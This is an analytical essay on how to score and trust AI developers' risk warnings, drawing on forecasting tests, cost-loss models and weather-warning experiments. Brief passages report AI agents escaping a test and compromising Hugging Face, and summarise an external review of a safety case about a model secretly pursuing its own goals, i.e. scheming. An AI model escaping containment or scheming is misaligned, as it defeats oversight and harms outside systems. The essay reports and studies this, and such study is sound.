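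Careless rounding can make a sensible forecaster seem to change their mind too much. Suppose someone's real belief stays at 30%, but the published figure alternates between 25% and 35%. Each change adds 0.01 of movement, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. After 21 changes, the movement equals all the uncertainty in a 30% forecast. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which used both kinds of test on AI agents, found that this sort of noise would make even a rational agent appear to overreact.

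Pooling across events can also strengthen Nordhaus's test when each series of forecasts is short, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes. But the AI companies' own warnings provide almost no data to pool.

### Moving dates for automated research

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have made the longest public series of revisions. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes much more capable. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

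| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which attributes the change mainly to faster progress on METR's time horizons and the growing usefulness of coding agents.

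In the full list, which starts in 2018, Kokotajlo moved the date earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier again. Of the eight revisions after the first, six went in the same direction as the one before. This resembles the slow adjustment Nordhaus found, but if each direction were a coin toss, six or more of the eight would match the previous one about 14% of the time. Lifland's revisions show similar runs, but he and Kokotajlo work together and respond to the same evidence, so his revisions aren't an independent test.

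The movement test is also unsuited to median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be quite likely for a rational person under some circumstances. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very suspicious in a probability, but not in the expected value of a quantity that could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Dates, unlike probabilities, have no natural limits. A better test would use the probability, at every revision, that AGI arrives by one fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

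Comparisons also mislead when the statistic or the question changes. After January's revision, several newspapers compared the group's old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new *median*, which exaggerated the delay. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier but also made them conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Part of any difference between forecasts from before and after that update reflects the new condition.

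According to the same update, events have moved at an estimated pace of about 70% to 90% of that in *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore predicted events too early, unlike most of the forecasts of test scores. Kokotajlo and Lifland had said at the time that they were very uncertain, and both had median forecasts later than 2027.

### "The next model" and "soon"

These tests don't work on the warning "the next model may cross the threshold". After each release, "the next model" refers to a different model, so a new probability is not a revision of the old one. A developer could give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% for three successive models without revising any of its forecasts.

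To test such a series, a judge has to convert it to a fixed date. Suppose the developer expects to release exactly three models before the end of 2027, and those are the chances that each crosses if the earlier ones did not. The chance that at least one crosses by the deadline is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 57%

| Models released without a crossing | Chance for the next model | Chance by the end of 2027 |
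|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 57% |
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |

The warnings about the next model grow more alarming while the forecast for the fixed date falls, even though both columns describe the same beliefs. To convert one into the other, the developer has to say how many models it expects to release and how their chances differ, and record any change in the release schedule as a reason for revision.

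A forecaster who always says "soon" might be coherent too. If the chance of a crossing stays at 10% a quarter, the right forecast for the next 12 months is always 34% until one happens. The median date then moves back by one year every year, which can look to outsiders like a failed prediction. The forecast for a fixed date helps distinguish the two, because a coherent forecaster should lower it as the date approaches without a crossing, as in the quarterly example above.

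A constant forecast can be coherent without being believable. As the earlier hazard-rate example showed, a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should lower their estimate as years pass without the event, unless new evidence points to a higher rate.

A deadline slides when a forecaster replaces a failed date with a new one and does not count the failure. For example, according to *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), the 1961 edition of the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook showed when the Soviet economy might overtake America's. Later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, which by 1980 had reached 2002 to 2012. Samuelson did not acknowledge the earlier failures and offered little explanation beyond bad weather in the Soviet Union.

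Kokotajlo's dates don't fit that description. The median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the time remaining shrank by two years. During 2025 the median moved later by about three and a half years, much more than the passing of time could explain, and in early 2026 it moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo published the changes and explained the main ones.

Anthropic has also forecast that AI of roughly this power could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would clearly prove false by mid-2027, but noted that the probability Anthropic had in mind was unclear. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%.

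## Models of when to warn and when a warning is believed

Even with a well-calibrated probability, a forecaster deciding when to raise an alarm still has to consider what people must give up to respond, how much harm a response prevents, and whether anyone will respond.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use a general version of the rule for the village lookout, who should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Protection costs C whether or not the danger is real, while doing nothing costs pL on average. People should therefore protect themselves when

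p > C/L

If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, a warning is justified when the probability of that loss is at least 2%. If a calibrated forecaster warns at exactly 2%, 49 in 50 of those warnings will be false alarms.

The forecaster's overall false-alarm ratio is lower, because the same rule also produces warnings at 30% and 80%. If every probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, the average probability behind a warning is 51% and the ratio is 49%. If the probabilities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2%, so that most are close to zero, the average is 4% and the ratio is 96%. Forecasts of catastrophes probably look more like the second case.

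Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his alarms turn out to be false. The villagers in the story stopped responding at a false alarm rate of about 67%.

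The rule works best when the same people bear both the cost and the loss. An AI developer bears much of the cost of delaying or restricting a model, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are outside the company. If the cost is 1 and the developer would bear only a tenth of a loss of 50, its private threshold is 1/5, or 20%, which is ten times the 2% threshold that is best for everyone.

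### When false alarms reduce compliance

The basic rule also assumes that everyone obeys every warning. Roulston and Smith introduced a compliance rate q, the share of people who act on a warning, and made it depend on the threshold w at which the forecaster starts to warn:

q = w^λ

A lower threshold produces more false alarms, so fewer people respond. The parameter λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone complies whatever the threshold.

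After a warning, the expected cost becomes qC + (1 − q)pL, because those who comply pay for protection and the others run the risk. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, and c stands for C/L, the average cost as a fraction of L is

1/2 − q × [(1 − w²)/2 − c(1 − w)]

The 1/2 is the average loss if people ignore every warning, and the bracket is what full compliance would save. Raising w above c shrinks the bracket but increases q, so the best threshold is higher than C/L. In the simplest case, where λ is 1 and c is very small, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%.

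The following table applies the formula to the earlier example, with a cost of 1 and a loss of 50.

| Intolerance of false alarms (λ) | Compliance if warnings start at 2% | Best threshold | Compliance at the best threshold | Fall in average cost from using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 31% | 79% | 45% |
| 1 | 2% | 58% | 58% | 36% |
| 3 | Almost zero | 78% | 47% | 18% |

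This may not be a good reason for a developer to warn only when it is fairly sure, because the table is for a case where high probabilities are as common as low ones. Roulston and Smith also tried distributions in which confident forecasts are rare. For intolerant users, raising the threshold then reduced the average cost by less than 5%, because a forecaster who waits for a confident forecast almost never gets one. Warnings about AI catastrophes are probably closer to this case, so a developer that waited for more certainty would mostly stay silent.

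The formula for compliance is also an assumption. Roulston and Smith chose it for its simplicity and say the real relationship is poorly understood. People may, for instance, copy their neighbours or remember only recent false alarms. It takes experiments to find out whether false alarms reduce compliance at all.

They recommend publishing the probability and letting each recipient decide. A warning without a probability relies on unstated assumptions about what protection costs the recipients and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its next model will be able to break into some common type of software. A company that can check its own code for 1% of the potential loss should do so, while a government whose only option is a ban costing 20% of the loss should wait. A single label such as "High" can't lead both to the right decision. People may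 still misread a published probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story posted on a forum, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong.

### Forty false alarms at a volcano

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, used the cost-loss model to estimate what a machine-learning system that reads seismic data would have been worth at five volcanoes. They scored it by

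value = 1 − (C × b + L × m) / L

where b is the number of false alarms and m is the share of eruptions that the system misses. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that is no better than never acting scores 0.

The 2014 eruption of Ontake in Japan killed 63 people. In a retrospective test covering 2013 and 2014, the system caught the eruption but also raised 40 false alarms. If the eruption counts as one correct alarm, about 98% of the alarms were false. The system would still have cut losses by about 90%, because a false alarm there means briefly closing some trails. By the formula, the loss from each false alarm was about 1/400 of the loss from the eruption, so it would have taken about 400 false alarms to cancel the benefit.

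At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, the estimated saving was 36%. Ardid and colleagues assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million, an average of $4 million per missed eruption. Under the basic rule, action would then be justified at a probability of 12.5% or more. In a separate calculation with a range of costs, the best cut-off for the system's output was about 0.89, so that output is probably a risk score and not a calibrated probability. Raw scores on AI tests can likewise rank models by danger, but they can't be compared with C/L until someone works out what probability each score implies.

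The estimates are optimistic in some ways. Ardid and colleagues could find the best thresholds only in hindsight and assumed that the authorities would act on every alarm, and the result for Ontake depends on a single eruption. They mention a possible extension, a "dynamic trust variable" that would fall after false alarms and recover after correct ones.

Their results for Ruapehu, also in New Zealand, look more like the AI record. Its two eruptions in the study period hurt nobody, and towards the end of the period precautions had cost more in total than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues attribute this to favourable timing and think the precautions were still worthwhile. They may be right, but their argument depends on a separate estimate of how often an eruption would catch people on the mountain, because without one, anyone could defend a useless alarm in the same way.

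Ardid and colleagues also reduced the number of alarms without making the system less sensitive. An alert at Whakaari began when the score passed a threshold and ended only after several consecutive days below it, so a series of brief spikes became one warning. Under this rule, alerts covered 7.2% of the days from 2015 to 2020, including the days before the fatal eruption.

### Warnings that change what they predict

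An evacuation doesn't stop an eruption, so anyone judging the forecast can still see whether it came true. But a warning about an AI model may prevent the harm it predicts, because it can prompt the developer to add safeguards or software makers to fix flaws.

A warning can also increase the danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders, but a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. In an example with invented numbers, a confirmed hazard carries a 10% chance of an accident. A warning lowers the chance to 7% if the rival keeps its pace and raises it to 11% if the rival accelerates. The warning is equally true in both cases, so the accident rate is a poor measure of its accuracy.

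Suppose a reader thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% chance of causing severe harm within a year if nobody restricts it.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% |
| A year without harm, no safeguards | 47% |
| A year without harm, safeguards that remove 90% of the risk | 49.7% |
| Negative result on a capability test | 9.5% |

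The last row assumes a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. One such test, run on a copy of the model without safeguards, provides far stronger evidence than a year without harm. It also measures capability, which safeguards don't change, since a filter blocks dangerous requests but the underlying model can still answer them. It is therefore better to score warnings against capability than against harm.

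A reader needs two probabilities from the forecaster to judge a forecast of harm fairly, such as 10% without safeguards and 1% with them. If the developer adds the safeguards, the reader should score the 1% forecast and void the 10% forecast, because there is no outcome to compare the latter with.

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it shouldn't automatically get credit for preventing it. The claim that their safeguards prevented it needs its own evidence, such as records of serious attempts that the filters blocked, or harm from a similar model without those filters.

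A warning can have some effect on a model's capabilities. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can delay the model or leave dangerous material out of its training data. A forecast about a future model should therefore specify how it will be scored if the developer changes its plans.

### The charge that danger sells

The cost-loss model assumes that a forecaster wants to minimise harm, but many critics think AI companies have other motives. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", mainly when discussing predictions about jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that alarming stories in system cards, which companies publish voluntarily, are free advertising. In the card for GPT-4, for example, OpenAI told such a story about the model but left out the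 prompts and interventions of the people involved.

The accusation became more pointed as the companies prepared to sell shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in mid-2026 in which both companies called for ways to slow AI development and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 in those two weeks. The Next Web accepts that the companies may sincerely want rules that bind their competitors too, but points out that they give up nothing by publishing a warning.

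*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September, cites experts who think the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation before the share sales and the US midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

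Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues more fully that the warnings are not a corporate plot. Experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The companies' leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies, in many cases before they worked in AI. Alexander also thinks such a plot would make no business sense.

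Those facts are strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell their products, but they don't establish whether a particular warning is accurate. A survey about human extinction can't show whether GPT-5 helped novices make weapons, and a sincere executive might still choose the most dramatic wording the evidence allows. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be true and still work as advertising. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people in the laboratories believe what they say, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it.

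Another reply is that warnings are bad for business because they can delay releases and invite regulation. Restricting a model certainly has a commercial downside, since Anthropic went two months without a general release of a Mythos-class model. A company that calls its products dangerous also gives officials a reason to act, though it would be hard to show that Anthropic's warnings caused the export-control order that later kept Claude Fable 5 from the public.

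The companies don't always accept the regulation their warnings imply. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Axios also reports that OpenAI paused some development in August after its agents escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face. That pause was costly, but it followed an incident rather than a warning.

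The cost of a warning affects which companies will give one. Suppose a dramatic warning brings a company publicity worth $10 million. If the warning costs nothing, a company with a harmless model gains by issuing it. If each warning commits the company to a delay that costs $50 million, only a company that fears a much larger loss will give one. A warning that comes with a delay, a restriction or support for binding audits therefore deserves more weight than the same words in a launch announcement.

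### Warnings between rivals

Ding's model shows that rewards for warning can be harmful even when every warning is true. In the model, a warning proves that the hazard exists, but the laboratory's rival has to guess how far its research has advanced. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and infers somewhat less progress from a warning.

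Ding's example compares two levels of outside reward for warning, measured against a world in which no laboratory can warn.

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

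With no outside reward, a laboratory in the model warns only when the benefit of alerting defenders exceeds the added danger from the rival, so voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. A modest reward reduces it further by leading laboratories to disclose findings they would have kept secret, but a large reward makes warnings harmful on balance. Publicity is one such reward, so if warnings of danger do attract it, even honest ones could increase the risk.

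If laboratories in the example can also report to defenders confidentially, the chance of acceleration after a public warning falls from 61% to 8% at the smaller reward, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

There is little evidence about how real companies respond. Ding notes that it isn't possible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Soon after the announcement, OpenAI expanded an existing programme that gives security workers special access, but that could have been purely defensive. There is clearer evidence that companies react to news of progress. OpenAI has said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

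Ding assumes that the rival believes the evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops that assumption. Two laboratories each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories set the level of risk at which they would act too high, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. (Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed.)

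The cost-loss rule roughly shows how such a trap could arise. Suppose a safety project costs each laboratory 1 and prevents a loss of 50, but a laboratory that acts alone also falls behind, which costs it another 9. Acting together is worthwhile if the risk of the loss is at least 2%, but acting alone is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 20%. If both laboratories see a 10% risk, each would act if the other did, but neither will go first. This example assumes that a laboratory gains nothing from pulling ahead. Any such gain would make cooperation harder.

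Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

The early-warning model's second result is that a laboratory can destroy trust by selecting which evidence to disclose so that a warning looks more severe. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, and a rival starts with a 10% belief that a model is dangerous. An alarming result on a single test announced in advance should raise that belief to 64%. If the laboratory could have run ten independent tests like this and shown only the most alarming result, a harmless model would have a 40% chance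 of producing at least one alarming result, so the rival's belief should rise only to 22%. The rival should apply the same discount to an honest laboratory that ran one test, unless the laboratory can prove that it ran no others.

In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 come close to meeting this condition, because Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses separately and neither depended entirely on the other's word. A laboratory far ahead of its rivals has no rival that close to verifying its evidence, and in Ding's model it is also the most likely to stay silent. The most important warnings may therefore be the hardest to get and to believe.

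### What outsiders could check

A rival that can verify a warning may also learn how to build the capability, so an independent evaluator is often a better choice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators usually get limited access, little information and only days to work. Two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access.

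| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the developer | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | See all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

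Even the first level can be useful if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators who can also read the model's reasoning can better tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Uncertainty about this left OpenAI with only upper bounds for GPT-6 Astra in biology. With more time and information, evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to overstate the ones they find.

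Scoring old warnings also requires access to old models. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests and developers can't publish only their most favourable runs. With that access, a laboratory trial that finishes a year after a warning could still test the model the warning was about. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, but neither it nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what kind.

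With wider access, evaluators could leak a company's secrets or the weak points of its safeguards, and those who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other protections used in established industries can manage most of these risks.

Reviewers can check published arguments without access to the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would take both an awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers found counterexamples to the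 claim about stealth, in which severe harm occurred without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error lost a trading firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The reviewers could not establish what Google DeepMind meant by "severe harm", which tools and safeguards the case covered, or whether the company had used the case to decide on a release. They also tried to judge how strongly each test result supported the company's claims, and found the exercise instructive but its outputs "not directly useful". *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming, the covert misbehaviour this review was about. The reviewers' experience suggests that any such score will be unreliable unless the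 developer first defines its terms.

Reviewers of a published case still see only what the developer chose to publish. Ding therefore recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold mandatory, confidential logs of developers' evaluations, in addition to the warnings developers choose to make public. An auditor could then count the alarming results a company never announced and check whether the announced ones were typical.

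## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and changed forecasts

Roulston and Smith assumed that people stop heeding warnings as more of them prove false, but they had no measurement of how strong this cry-wolf effect is. Psychologists have since looked for it in the laboratory, and other researchers in how people respond to tornadoes and hurricanes. The effect in the experiments was modest, and forecasters gained more by stating a probability than by warning slightly less often.

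### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to keep a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the same task and gives the full figures. Its 388 participants, all students, saw a temperature forecast for each of 60 nights and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

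Most participants also got advice from a computer program. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt, which changed how often it missed a freeze as well as how often it gave a false alarm.

| Program recommends salt from | Recommendations to salt | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
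| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance here compares participants' choices with those of a group that had no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the fable would suggest, but compliance did not keep rising with it. The program that warned least often, only when the chance of freezing reached 40%, got the highest trust rating but had no influence on participants' decisions. Ignoring it was sensible, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Always following its advice would have had an expected cost of about $1,138 a night, while the participants who had only its advice averaged $1,042. How much people say they trust a warning system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will or should act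 on its warnings.

LeClerc then compared two remedies for a forecaster who is losing people's trust. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Compliance would have risen by half under Roulston and Smith's formula with λ at 1. LeClerc measured compliance differently, but would probably have detected an effect that large.

The other remedy kept the threshold at 20% and showed the chance of freezing next to the advice. This improved compliance and decisions and raised trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase in trust was only marginally significant. Following the 20% rule perfectly would have saved about $164 a night compared with the group that had no advice. Participants with advice alone achieved about a fifth of that saving, and those who also saw the probability achieved more than half.

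The experiment tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, so it can't show how people would respond to the much higher ratios that are normal for rare events. Of the four groups, the one with the most false alarms made the worst decisions, so the effect could be larger at higher ratios.

### Probabilities against flat recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used a game that didn't involve weather. In each of 100 rounds, players could either pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied between rounds and averaged 50%. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the 240 players, so without a forecast their best policy was to take the risk. It cost 25 tokens for the other half, so their best policy without a forecast was to pay. Some players saw the chance of a loss in each round, some got a recommendation based on it,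 some got both, and some got neither.

The better format depended on whether the forecast told players to do what they would have done anyway.

| Share of rounds in which players took the best action | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast supports the usual action | 86–87% | 78–81% | 83% |
| Forecast calls for a change | 62–68% | 88–94% | 82–91% |

The lower row is more relevant because a warning normally calls for a change. The group whose situation is most like an AI warning is probably the one for whom protection was expensive and taking the risk was normal. When the forecast called for protection, 62% of choices in that group followed a recommendation, against 88% with a probability.

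Bolton and Katok attribute much of this difference to the cry-wolf effect. They counted every forecast that pointed to what turned out to be the wrong action as a false alarm, so their count includes misses. In their statistical model, each such error lowered the odds that a player would heed the next call for a change by roughly 5% if the player saw probabilities, and by 9% if the player had only recommendations. Ten errors would cut the odds by about 42% and 61% respectively, other things being equal. (Other things were not quite equal, because players also got better at following forecasts with practice.)

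A player who reads "70%" has been told to expect some errors, but an instruction to pay, given without a probability, sounds certain and looks wrong when no loss occurs. In a second study, with 118 players, Bolton and Katok tested whether an explanation could work as well as a probability. They told some players how the recommendation weighed the expected loss against the cost of protection. The explanation made no significant difference for players who had only recommendations. As before, adding the probability made players much more likely to protect themselves when they should. This is a reason to doubt that a developer can make a bare "High" rating credible by publishing the framework behind it, though the players were not judging a real institution.

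### When the forecast changes

Forecasters also worry that people will stop trusting them if they keep changing their forecasts. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned on a Wednesday of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) gives this as an example of forecasters giving up accuracy to stay consistent.

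To find out whether changed forecasts or wrong ones matter more, researchers asked students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. Each trial gave them a Monday and a Tuesday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall. They advised closing if they expected at least six inches, then learned how much snow fell and rated their trust from 1 to 6. The two forecasts sometimes differed, and the later one was sometimes wrong.

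In the first experiment, with 363 participants in the analysis, average trust was 3.35 when Tuesday's forecast was right and 2.93 when it was wrong. It was 3.21 when the forecast stayed the same and 3.07 when it changed. The table gives these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Effect of inaccuracy (d) | Effect of inconsistency (d) | Trust if changed but right | Trust if unchanged but wrong |
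|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The last two columns come closest to a forecaster's real choice between updating a forecast and keeping one that is probably now wrong. Participants trusted the updated forecast more in the first two experiments. In the third, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

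The third experiment is the fairest comparison. In the others, every inaccurate forecast was on the wrong side of six inches, but only half of the changes crossed that line. When Burgeno and Joslyn made all the changes cross it, the effect of inconsistency rose to 0.61. People seem to mind a revision more when it reverses what they ought to do. If so, an AI developer whose estimate goes from 10% to 15% would lose less trust than one that announces that a model has crossed a threshold and later retracts the announcement, even if the evidence changed by the same amount in both cases.

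Participants treated the later forecast as a replacement for the earlier one. When they estimated the snowfall themselves, they gave Tuesday's forecast at least six times as much weight as Monday's in every experiment. They also became more careful after a change. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Distrust did not build up much. Each forecasting company had a fictitious name and was always consistent or always inconsistent, but trust in the inconsistent ones did not steadily decline.

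### Real snow forecasts

These experiments used small, carefully balanced errors. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust and Decision-Making* (Burgeno, 2022) repeated the task with 130 pairs of forecasts based on a snowstorm that crossed the eastern United States in February 2017. The study used data from 398 students and appeared as a journal article in 2023. Half of the students also saw the chance of six or more inches of snow.

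Inaccuracy again reduced trust, with each inch of error raising the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. But each inch of difference between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts reduced those odds by about 7%, so participants trusted forecasts slightly more when they had changed.

Burgeno suggests that a changed forecast alerted people to uncertainty and prompted useful caution. Participants may instead have trusted the forecasts with large changes because they were easy to use. In this set, large changes tended to come with a high chance of heavy snow (the correlation was 0.67), and on such days the right decision was often obvious. The result is good evidence that changes need not destroy trust, but weaker evidence that they create it.

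Showing participants the probability reduced the odds of a lower rating by about 20% overall. It also slightly reduced the effect of inaccuracy. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 14% for participants who saw probabilities and by 17% for those who did not. Participants who saw probabilities also made better decisions. Burgeno had adjusted the forecasts so that the stated probabilities were well calibrated, but the probabilities an AI developer states might not be.

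### When forecasters disagree

People hear about AI risks from several companies and outside groups at once, and these sources often disagree. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, adapted the school task to include forecasts from more than one source. Their 349 participants saw two companies' forecasts for the next day side by side. Half of the pairs agreed, and the others were two inches apart, on opposite sides of the closing line.

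Before the snow fell, trust in a forecaster averaged 3.11 when the other forecaster agreed and 2.95 when the other disagreed. Once participants knew the outcome, disagreement had no significant overall effect on trust. Accuracy had a very large effect, with trust averaging 3.51 for a correct forecaster and 2.40 for an incorrect one. An incorrect forecaster kept slightly more trust if the other had disagreed (2.49) than if the other had agreed (2.31). Su and colleagues think this is because disagreement had prepared people for an error.

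When the forecasters disagreed, participants also thought a wider range of snowfall was possible, felt less confident in their own decisions and closed schools 63% of the time, compared with 57% when the forecasters agreed. METR and Anthropic have publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed an early-warning threshold. If readers of AI warnings behave like these students, such a dispute should make them more careful without greatly reducing their trust in either side.

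### Tornado deaths and false alarms

The strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. The size of the effect depended on the area and period over which they measured false alarms, but they found an effect under every definition.

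That looks far larger than any effect in the road-salting experiment. The two results may still be compatible, because a small change in behaviour can cause a large change in deaths. As an invented example, suppose 80% of people shelter after a warning and only those who don't are at risk. If false alarms reduce the share who shelter to 76%, the number at risk rises from 20 to 24 in 100, and expected deaths rise by 20%. An experiment with a few hundred students could easily miss a fall of four percentage points.

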